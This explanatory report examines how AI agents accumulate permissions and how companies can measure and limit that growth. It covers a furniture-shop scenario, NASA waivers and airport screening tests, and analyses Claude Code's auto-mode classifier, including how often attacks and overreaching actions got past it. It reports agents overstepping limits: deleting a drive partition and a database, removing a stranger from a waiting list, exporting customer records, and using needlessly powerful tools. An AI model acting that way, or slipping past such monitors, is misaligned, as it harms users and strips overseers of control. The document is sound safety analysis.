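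Agents sometimes use permissions they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks for which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of them chose a more powerful tool more than 30% of the time, and one small model, Qwen3-8B, did so 65% of the time. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%. Many of the models switched to more powerful tools after another tool had failed. When an agent uses needlessly powerful tools, its excess permissions look necessary, so checking which permissions it uses is better at finding forgotten access than excessive access.

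A reviewer can count the reachable systems by listing those the agent can act on directly, adding any system that one of those can send instructions to, and repeating this until no new names appear. The shop's agent acts directly on tickets, payments, customer accounts and the back office. The back office sends instructions to the warehouse and the courier's booking system, so the agent can reach six systems. Yu and colleagues similarly distinguish the authority someone has granted an agent from the authority it can reach. They suggest working out reachable authority from active tokens, delegated credentials and cached sessions. Their simulation contained no indirect routes, so they haven't tested how well this works. A reviewer would also have to search the files the agent can read, since the PocketOS agent found its token in one.

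Yu and colleagues also count the permissions that remain after a task has ended. In their replayed workflows, an agent that received only the permissions its task required still had an average of 5.5 when it finished, compared with 22.3 for an agent with full access. A company could easily count these, because once a task is over, nobody has to judge which permissions the next step needs.

An action should count as reversible only if somebody has successfully reversed one like it, including its effects on other people. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Google's coding agent Antigravity set out to clear one project's cache and deleted the user's entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and most attempts at recovery failed, although people usually think of deleting a file as reversible. In another case, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from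 a waiting list and couldn't restore her place.

The share of irreversible actions can also fall while the danger stays the same. If the shop's agent starts looking up product manuals and adds 4,000 harmless actions a day, its 60 irreversible daily refunds fall from 3% of all actions to 1%. The shop should report the number of irreversible actions alongside their share.

The largest possible loss from a single action depends on how much that action can cover. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $40, a stolen sofa costs $3,000 and a cancelled order costs $100 in lost profit. If the back office accepts a list of up to 200 orders, one cancellation could cost $20,000, far more than a stolen sofa. Wang and colleagues report that someone used one request, phrased as routine administration, to persuade a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records.

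This measure misses harm that takes several actions. Changing a customer's email address costs the shop nothing, but it can let someone steal the sofa. And 900 wrong refunds of $40 in one day would cost $36,000, more than the worst single action. The shop would also need a figure for the most money the agent could lose in a day.

### Old exceptions and the Columbia waivers

An exception is a departure from the company's own rule, such as removing the approval click in April. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. The average age of the exceptions is misleading because new exceptions lower it. If a company has four exceptions that are each a year old and grants four more today, the average age falls to six months. The age of the oldest exception and the number with no end date are more informative.

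NASA's waivers are the best-documented case of accumulated exceptions. After the loss of Columbia, *Florida Today* reported that the shuttle had flown with 1,672 waivers for accepted flaws in critical systems, twice as many as when Challenger exploded, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*. NASA then reviewed the list. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme's deputy manager, said that removing clutter and out-of-date paperwork would keep managers' attention on the real problems. Even harmless old exceptions therefore make the dangerous ones harder to find.

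The number of waivers doesn't show how much risk NASA had accepted. A member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board told TIME that the waivers made "a pretty deep stack", but that many were legitimate and every launch would have some. According to a status report published by SpaceRef, a space news site, too many waivers lasted for the life of the programme, with no plan to return to the requirement, and inconvenience or schedule difficulty is never a sufficient reason for one. A company could likewise check whether its agents' exceptions lack an end date or are justified only by convenience.

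The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had relied on past success instead of sound engineering, such as testing to find out why a system wasn't meeting its requirements. It recommended that an independent engineering authority take charge of all waivers. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quotes board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." By the same reasoning, the support manager who benefits from the agent's exceptions shouldn't be the only one reviewing the list.

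### Measures of supervision

The approval rate, which is the share of reviewed requests that people approve, is easy to calculate but ambiguous. If it rises from 94% to 97%, refusals fall from 6% to 3%. The agent may be making half as many bad requests, or the staff may be missing more of them.

Planting bad requests among the agent's real ones can show whether a fall in refusals means that the agent has improved or that supervision has got worse. Suppose staff used to refuse six requests in a hundred and now refuse three. If they caught 75% of planted requests both before and after the change, the agent's bad requests have fallen from about eight in a hundred to about four, so the agent has improved. If their catch rate fell from 75% to 37.5%, the agent is still making about eight bad requests in a hundred and supervision has got worse. This calculation assumes that staff never refuse a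 good request and that planted requests are as hard to spot as real bad ones.

Time per approval runs from when a request appears on the reviewer's screen to when she answers. A median of two seconds for requests that take twenty seconds to read is strong evidence that she isn't reading them. A long time is much weaker evidence that she is, because the request may have waited while she had lunch. The shop can also calculate the most time a reviewer could spend on each request. If one person approves 900 refunds in an eight-hour day, she has an average of at most 32 seconds for each. This calculation doesn't require a record of individual clicks, and it would have shown the manager the problem with the June sale in advance.

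A company can also count how many refused actions later get standing permission. If staff refused 20 kinds of action in one quarter, and a "don't ask again" rule or a new permission allows five of them without approval three months later, the figure is 25%. Each of the five deserves a closer look, because the company may have fixed the reason for the refusal, or someone may have got tired of being asked.

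### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have long used planted tests as routine monitoring. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, which they almost never see. In threat image projection, the software adds a stored image of a prohibited item to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the image was planted. If it was, she checks the X-ray again without the added image, and otherwise staff inspect the bag. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea, which predates airport screening, to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

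Regular fake threats measure whether screeners would notice a real bomb. They may also help screeners notice one, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined how well the measurement works, using the results of 1,199,838 fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many fakes are needed to tell a good screener from a poor one. Some fakes are much easier than others, so a screener's score on a short test depends mostly on luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. The usual minimum is 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups, and decisions about individuals need at least 0.8.

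About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The airport's data fitted this formula well. Raising the reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many fakes, which in the first half-year meant 357 per screener instead of 93.

Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these. A screener whose score on the fakes was one standard deviation better had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item. The scores therefore predict performance on real items but exaggerate it, because screeners caught a larger share of the fakes.

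The test also became less informative over time. In the last three half-years, screeners caught about 90% or more of the fakes, which left little room for differences between them. By the end, reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 189 fakes. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. The data can't separate these explanations, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. Hofer and Schwaninger had already recommended a large and representative collection of images in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005).

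### Planting tests for an agent's reviewers

Suppose the furniture shop restores the approval step and plants wrong refunds among the real ones. The payment system must recognise the planted refunds and block them if someone approves them. At 60 refunds a day, with 3% planted, the shop would need about eight weeks to plant 100. If four employees share the work, each would take about 32 weeks to see 100, and the agent might have several new permissions by then.

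The shop can therefore measure the team's catch rate much sooner than any one person's. If the team catches 80 of the first 100, its true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a collapse in attention, but not a decline of a few percentage points.

Planted tests work worst for the rarest approvals, which are often the most important. An agent that requests one change to a live database each working day makes about 250 requests a year. If the company planted fake requests at a rate of 3%, it would plant only seven or eight a year. If it planted many more, its engineers would spend much of their time reviewing fakes and would learn to expect them. Airports have a related problem, because a screener who knows that a bag contains no fake threat may wrongly assume that it is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore advise keeping covert tests as well.

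A reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted request, so the shop also has to record how many good requests its staff refuse. The airport's system couldn't measure this, because many of the bags screeners rejected broke ordinary rules, such as the limit on liquids.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used a similar method, but each tester saw only one planted command, in an artificial project. The experiment supports the idea that planted commands can reveal inattention. No one has yet tested whether planting them regularly would keep developers attentive on their own projects, as it is meant to do for screeners.

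### Adding up small changes

A cumulative sum is a method from industrial quality control for detecting a small change that persists. Suppose a company counts the new write permissions that an agent receives each week, meaning permissions to change something rather than just read it. It decides that three a week is tolerable. Each week it adds the new permissions to a running total and subtracts three. If the total would fall below zero, the company sets it to zero, so that a quiet month doesn't earn the agent credit for later. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds five. If *x* is this week's count, the new total is

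*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − 3)

| Week | New write permissions | Count minus 3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | +1 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | +2 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | +2 | 6 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds in week six, when the agent has received 23 new write permissions. A simpler rule that flags any week with at least two more new permissions than the week before would never trigger, because the weekly count never rises by more than one.

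The method's false alarm rate depends heavily on the number subtracted. Suppose the weekly count of new permissions follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events. This rule would then raise a false alarm about once in eight years if the agent's normal rate is two new permissions a week, but about every 19 weeks if it is three. The number subtracted should therefore lie between the normal rate and the rate that would worry the company.

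The cumulative sum detects changes in the rate of growth, so it misses steady growth. An agent that receives exactly three new write permissions every week never sets off the alarm, but after a year it has 156 more than at launch. A company still needs to compare current permissions with those at launch to see how much the agent's authority has grown.

Both comparisons count permission to add a label to a ticket the same as permission to delete a database. When Yu and colleagues weighted permissions by risk, their ranking of the ways of granting access stayed the same, but they caution that two sets of weights are too few to show that the ranking would always hold. Removing an approval step should also count as a new permission, or the method will miss the change the furniture shop made in April.

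The counts also have to be complete. The Columbia board, in findings compiled by Spaceflight Now, criticised NASA for not adequately analysing trends in foam loss. For 30% of missions, NASA lacked images good enough to show whether foam had come off. It missed two losses from the part of the tank that shed the fatal piece until the board made it re-examine old images. NASA also had plenty of safety data, but in several databases that it couldn't easily combine. A company that runs agents may have the same difficulty if its access requests are in a ticketing system, its tokens in a cloud account and its "don't ask again" rules on individual laptops.

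### Near misses and ordinary work

A log of completed actions leaves out what the agent tried and failed to do. In Yu and colleagues' mail experiment, the model still tried to send the planted message in the three runs where its permission had expired. Such a log would show nothing wrong in those runs, although the model had behaved no better than in the others. Those three attempts were near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. A company could collect many such cases by recording the requests its systems deny. Most denied requests will be ordinary mistakes, so someone has to read a sample.

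Systems don't record some near misses, such as when an employee happens to notice a wrong refund just before approving a batch. To encourage pilots to report such events, American aviation has NASA collect the reports instead of the regulator and offers pilots some protection from penalties. A company can't use the number of reports as a simple measure of safety, because a fall can mean fewer problems or less interest in reporting them, as perhaps happened at NASA.

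Airlines also monitor ordinary flights. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, trained observers sit in the cockpit and note the difficulties the crew meets, the errors it makes and how it handles both. The airline agrees not to use the notes to discipline anyone. Without waiting for an accident, the airline can see shortcuts that have become so normal that no pilot would think of reporting them.

An observer at the furniture shop could spend an afternoon watching the support staff handle refund requests. She might see them approve a batch of requests without reading them, or learn that new employees think batch approval is the official procedure. Neither would be obvious from a list of permissions. People are probably more careful when an observer is in the room, so she would tend to underestimate the problem. In one afternoon, she might also miss the busy week when the habits change.

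### Limits of the measures

Justified growth in an agent's permissions looks the same in the data as permission creep. Suppose two shops give their agents the same permissions between January and June, but only one reassesses the combined risk. Both agents can reach the same systems and cause the same losses, so telling the shops apart requires reading the reasons for the grants and checking whether anyone considered the grants together. An alarm is therefore a reason to reassess the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent's access is wrong.

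People can also improve the numbers without reducing the risk. An administrator can lower the permission count by replacing 12 permissions with one broad role, and a manager can renew an old exception to reset its age to zero. A reviewer whose employer tracks her approval time can wait ten seconds before approving a request she hasn't read.

Changing a definition can have the same effect, even if nobody intends it. The Columbia board found that in 2001 the Kennedy Space Center split the standard category "foreign object damage" into two, one of which was much more permissive. When NASA stopped classing foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, the anomaly count would have improved even though foam was still coming off. The baseline should therefore include the definitions as well as the numbers.

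Inherited credentials make every measure less reliable. If an agent runs under the support manager's account, the logs record its actions as hers. Her own work also makes the agent's permissions look used, so a review might find no excess even if the agent needs only a tenth of them. Microsoft recommends recording the agent's identity, role and scope of access, the user it acted for, and a code that links each step across systems. It considers a log that contains only the model's replies useless for an investigation.

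The most serious gap is that nobody has validated a threshold for agents. Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 agents with two formulas. The formulas ranked the agents similarly (a correlation of 0.73) but gave them the same risk label only 46% of the time, so an agent could count as "moderate" or "elevated" depending on the formula. Yu and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether leftover permissions predict harm.

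To validate a threshold, researchers would have to record these measures for many deployments over months and see whether the agents above the threshold caused more incidents. Until someone does this, a company that sets its threshold at 25% growth or a running total of five is choosing how often to reassess its agents, and it has no evidence that an agent just below the threshold is safe.

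## When should an agent get more authority, and what can limit the increase?

An alarm gives the furniture shop a reason to reassess its agent, but the shop may conclude that the agent should have more authority. Narrow access takes up staff time every day, and people often find a way round a rule that slows them down.

### The case for letting agents do more

When a company requires approval for every command, its employees may switch the approval prompts off. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. A sandbox also avoids the prompts, but Anthropic describes it as high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

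Many prompts may also be unnecessary. In *Aegis OS* (2026), a proposed system for running coding agents, the agent works on a private copy of the project and asks for approval once per task, before its changes reach the original. In a simulation of 50 tasks and 1,500 tool calls, this cut prompts by 94%, which implies a fall from about 860 to 50. The simulation assumed a person spends five seconds on each prompt, but checking a whole task's work takes much longer than checking one command. The result shows that an agent can work with few interruptions, but it doesn't show that people would catch more of its mistakes.

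Anthropic argues that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, while 99.9% of Claude Code's turns were shorter than about 42 minutes. Anthropic concedes that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how long a task would take a person, in a setting where mistakes have no real consequences. The 50% success rate also weakens the argument, because a programmer can discard failed attempts but a shop can't discard mistaken refunds in the same way.

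A stronger argument for reducing oversight is that people make mistakes too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for tracking how much AI research is done by AI, notes that high-stakes actions could need less oversight if AI systems became much more reliable than people. An approval step might then add only delay and the approver's own errors.

### Why each expansion needs its own evidence

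Barkett and colleagues want AI developers to treat earlier deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and to produce new safety evidence for each more capable generation of models. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, applies a similar rule to individual agents. She divides an agent's work into classes of action and widens its authority in one class at a time. She argues that hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that the agent can safely replace passwords and keys. Restarting again can often fix a bad restart, but a mistake in replacing passwords or keys may lock the operators out.

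Jarmak is wary of simple cut-offs. One practitioner suggests giving an agent more authority once people approve roughly 95% of its proposals unchanged, but offers no measurements to support that number. If people approve 90% of an agent's proposals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98% when the sample is ten proposals, and from 83% to 94% when it is 100. An approval rate can also include proposals that people corrected. If the shop's staff approve 190 of 200 proposed refunds but change the amount on 30 of them, the approval rate is 95%, but only 80% of the proposals were approved unchanged.

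Jarmak concludes that even a perfect deployment record can't justify giving an agent wider authority if severe failures are too rare to show up in that record.

Collecting new evidence for every new permission could easily take more time than the agent saves, and low-risk permissions, such as labeling tickets, don't need a trial. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes sorting actions into five classes, R0 to R4, by how easily someone can reverse them. By default, tools that only read data go into R0, and tools that act on the outside world go into R4. Tools that act within a closed system go into R1 if they destroy nothing and R3 if they do. The software sorts tools by their descriptive labels and puts any tool without a trusted label into R4. It asks a person before any action in classes R2 to R4. A team could use similar classes to decide which new permissions need a trial.

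### Should the shop raise the limit to $5,000?

The support manager wants to raise the agent's refund limit from $50 to $5,000. The agent's record with small refunds isn't enough to justify the increase, because at the same error rate, mistakes could cost a hundred times as much.

She should start with what the shop would gain. Suppose an employee earns $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on a $5,000 refund. Automating it saves $5 and puts $5,000 at risk, so the shop breaks even if the agent wrongly pays one more refund per thousand than the employee would. A $50 refund takes the employee a minute, which costs 50 cents, so the shop breaks even at one extra mistake per hundred, ten times the rate it can accept on the large refunds. If the shop handles three $5,000 refunds a day, automating them would save half an hour of staff time.

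The manager then describes the new action, paying a customer up to $5,000 without anyone's approval, and its worst outcome. At worst, someone who finds a ticket that fools the agent could send 40 like it overnight and collect $200,000. Barkett and colleagues recommend a pre-mortem, in which people imagine before a launch that it has failed and work out which decisions could have caused the failure. At the shop, this exercise should bring up the agent's permission to edit accounts, which would help a thief pose as a customer.

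The shop can test the agent on large refunds without letting it pay any. Staff can give it last year's large requests, for which they know the right answer, and write fraudulent ones designed to fool it. After that, the agent can propose a decision on each new request, while an employee decides before seeing the proposal. At three requests a day, 100 comparisons take about five weeks. If the supplier replaces the model in week three, the shop has to decide how much of the test record still applies to the new model.

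Before the agent pays its first large refund, the manager should write down what would make her withdraw the permission. For example, she could decide to bring back employee approval if two of the first 100 large refunds are wrong.

| True error rate on large refunds | Chance that the rule stops the agent |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 5% | 96% |

The rule would catch a bad failure and rarely stop a good agent, but it would probably pass an agent that is wrong once in a hundred times, which is ten times the break-even rate for extra mistakes. She also needs to limit the total the agent can pay out. Setting the conditions early helps, because a team that already depends on a permission will find reasons to keep it, much as Mulloy waived the launch constraint six times.

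The support manager shouldn't make the final decision alone, because her team benefits from the time saved. Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report through managers who aren't responsible for delivery dates, and that nobody under pressure to launch can overrule them. A furniture shop has no safety staff, but its finance manager would have to account for the losses and isn't judged on how fast the support team closes tickets. Those incentives may also make him too cautious, so when he refuses an increase, he should record his reasons and what the shop would lose by refusing. Given these numbers, he might reasonably approve a $500 limit with a daily cap and leave the largest refunds to the staff.

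### Doctors, drivers and medical software

Medicine also extends authority one activity at a time. *Entrustability of professional activities and competency-based training* (ten Cate, 2005) proposed that supervisors decide how far to trust a trainee separately for each activity, such as admitting a patient. In later versions of the scheme, the trainee moves from observing to working under direct supervision, then with a supervisor nearby, then alone.

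The evidence that closer supervision reduces harm is mixed. Finn and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial with 22 senior doctors at an American hospital, reported in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education*. When the senior doctors joined the trainees' rounds, there were 91 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 108 when they were available if needed. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The trainees also felt less independent when the senior doctors joined their rounds.

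Graduated driver licensing has better evidence. A new driver first drives only with a supervising adult, then alone but with restrictions on night driving and young passengers, and finally without restrictions. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviewed 34 studies. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head of population fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year. Part of this fall may come from 16-year-olds driving less, just as an agent with little to do makes few mistakes.

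Restrictions can also postpone harm. In *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) found that the strongest American graduated licensing programmes were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes at age 16 but a 12% higher rate at 18. One possible reason is that some teenagers wait to get a licence until they are 18, when the restrictions no longer apply in many states, and so miss the supervised practice.

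Drivers and doctors improve with practice, but a shop's agent usually doesn't get better at refunds just by having people approve them. Unless someone retrains it or rewrites its instructions, only the people who run it learn from a supervised period. The shop should decide whether to give the agent more authority based on the cases it has handled, not on how many months it has been running.

Medical software is a closer comparison, because it can change overnight. Since December 2022, American law has allowed manufacturers to agree some changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". FDA guidance says the plan should list the changes, explain how the manufacturer will test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.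 Other significant changes still need one. There seems to be little good evidence on whether these plans protect patients. But the furniture shop could easily copy the idea by agreeing with the finance manager in January which permissions the agent might get later and what tests it would have to pass for each.

### Technical limits and how they fail

Software can enforce some limits even when people are busy or careless. Expiring credentials, for example, end old access that nobody has removed. AWS recommends credentials that last between 15 and 60 minutes. A stolen token would then stop working within an hour, but this wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, which was deleted in nine seconds. Expiry also achieves little if a script automatically renews the credential.

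AWS also recommends granting elevated access for one operation and revoking it automatically afterwards. This prevents permissions from accumulating between tasks, but the agent can still make a mistake or follow a planted instruction during the task. If the workflow approves every request, temporary access is little better than permanent access.

Caps on value and volume limit the damage even if nobody knows the agent's error rate. If the payment system blocks the agent from paying out more than $10,000 a day, the thief with 40 tickets gets $10,000 on the first night instead of $200,000. He could still collect $200,000 in 20 days if nobody noticed, so the total loss depends on how quickly someone checks. A cap on refunds also doesn't limit the harm from a changed address or a leaked customer list. People can also raise caps one step at a time. AWS suggests setting a separate ceiling on each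 agent's role, which still applies if someone later adds permissions to the role.

A delay before an irreversible action gives people time to cancel it, but only if someone checks during the delay and every route to the action has one. Railway's older interface had no such delay. Delays are also unpopular with customers who are waiting for their money.

*Can You Undo It?* describes an alternative in which the software saves the current state before the agent changes it. An action can then move to a lower class, but only if the software first confirms the saved copy. A company can't lower the class of actions that disclose information, presumably because restoring a saved copy can't undo a disclosure, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger.

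The last limit is an approval that the agent can't inherit from its user, unlike the sign-off procedure in which Kiro inherited an engineer's place. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations in which agents can edit the user's project files freely. Even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands, an agent needs approval to submit a computation or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where it could change its own permissions. This limit has an exception too, an "autopilot" level at which the agent acts without confirmation.

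A separate approval requirement can also exist without controlling what agents do. Jarmak built a queue in which agents had to wait for a person's decision, but an audit found ways around it. Some scripts let the action through if a required component was missing. She therefore recommends testing an approval step by rejecting a real request and checking that the action doesn't happen. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that people can also weaken approval by granting exceptions easily or approving requests with little scrutiny.

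### How Claude Code's automated check decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with checks by a second language model, called the classifier. According to Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode, the agent can read files, search, and edit files within the project without review by the classifier, because these actions change nothing or are easy to reverse. Auto mode also suspends any saved rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs, since commands allowed by those rules would bypass the classifier.

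The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the contents because they might include planted instructions. As a result, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or guessed it.

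The check has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, and the second uses slower, written reasoning to reconsider whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted this increase in exchange for fewer false alarms.

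When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Sometimes it made this mistake because the user had approved a similar action earlier, much as a manager might take approval of small refunds as approval of large ones.

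### What the tests found

The published tests differ a lot in what they asked the classifier to catch.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
| 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% |

The first two figures come from tests that used an older model as the classifier. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate in such situations could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

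The 7% comes from a two-week project in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic the attacks that got through, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo wrote the attacks to find weaknesses. But an attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting past the classifier, ten attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success.

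Serious unrequested harm was also less common among flagged sessions in auto mode (2.4%) than among those with manual approval (6.3%), and the gap held at every level of severity. But Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode, so the rate across all sessions could still be higher in auto mode. If there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would have involved serious harm.

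The test with 720 planted-instruction attacks, none of which succeeded in auto mode, is also weaker evidence for the classifier than it looks. Only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded even with permission checks bypassed and no extra safeguards, so there was little left for the classifier to stop. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks tuned against the newer ones might succeed more often.

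Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but objects that it still let through 11% of the testers' dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation and a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Later in August, Willison (2026) discussed a case from Rehberger in which the classifier let a malicious program start and then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. He agreed with Rehberger that only a sandbox is safe wherever an attacker might take an interest.

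### Was the new default learning or drift?

Anthropic rolled out auto mode in steps. It introduced the feature as a preview on 24 March and announced on 10 July that all users could turn it on (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. By November, new versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations set up to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

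Several things suggest learning. Anthropic tested auto mode before changing the default, had outside firms run some of the tests, and retested its improvements on previously unseen attacks. It also published the 17% figure, even though it was unflattering. The evidence is fairly good that auto mode is safer for users who had been bypassing prompts or approving them without reading them.

Users who carefully approve every action have more reason to hesitate. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for them. By August, it was comparing auto mode with an average user, and it made auto mode the default for both careful and careless users. Careful users can switch back, but a default mostly affects people who never think about the setting.

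The October expansion is harder to justify from the published evidence. Anthropic notes that the data in its August post are specific to Claude Code, where users can often restore an earlier version of a file. Its other apps can involve work that is harder to undo. Anthropic says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products. It may have tested the other apps privately, but the August results don't show how well the classifier works in them.

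Auto mode also weakens another safeguard, the agent's own pauses to ask for clarification. Anthropic called these pauses an important kind of oversight in February, yet auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without them. This may be a reasonable trade, but the August tests didn't measure it separately.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons for turning auto mode on by default. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. In Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, says that his team has used auto mode exclusively "for many months" and that he couldn't imagine going back to prompts. That shows the team likes it, but months of uneventful use by experts are weak evidence that it is safe for everyone else.

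The August change looks more like learning than drift, while the October change looks like an expansion that relied partly on evidence from a different setting. Anthropic could reverse either change quickly because it can turn auto mode off from its own servers, but it hasn't published what rate of harm would make it do so.

### What the rules require when an agent's role changes

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to have the system assessed again if it undergoes a "substantial modification" after launch. The rule covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess whether someone should get credit. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.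 For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider does the assessment itself.

A company that only uses an AI system can legally become its provider if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Raising the agent's refund limit, even to $5,000, wouldn't make the furniture shop a provider. Letting the agent decide which customers can pay in instalments probably would, because that involves judging their creditworthiness.

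Removing an approval click from a high-risk system could count as a substantial modification, because the Act requires effective human oversight. A series of small changes, each of which might be too minor to count alone, is harder to classify because the definition refers to "a change" and gives no method for adding them up. The Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying the rule.

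These duties haven't started yet. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even after those dates, a system already on the market by then will generally be exempt until someone significantly changes its design.

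The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to a rule against permission creep. An organisation whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people must assess that risk beforehand and, where necessary, review the assessment when the risk changes. If the furniture shop's agent needed such an assessment in January, the permission to edit customer accounts would have been a good reason to review the assessment in May.

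Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before launch, introduce the agent gradually, and keep testing and monitoring it afterwards. It also recommends requiring human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and checking regularly that this oversight still works. The framework is voluntary, but companies are still responsible under existing law for what their agents do.
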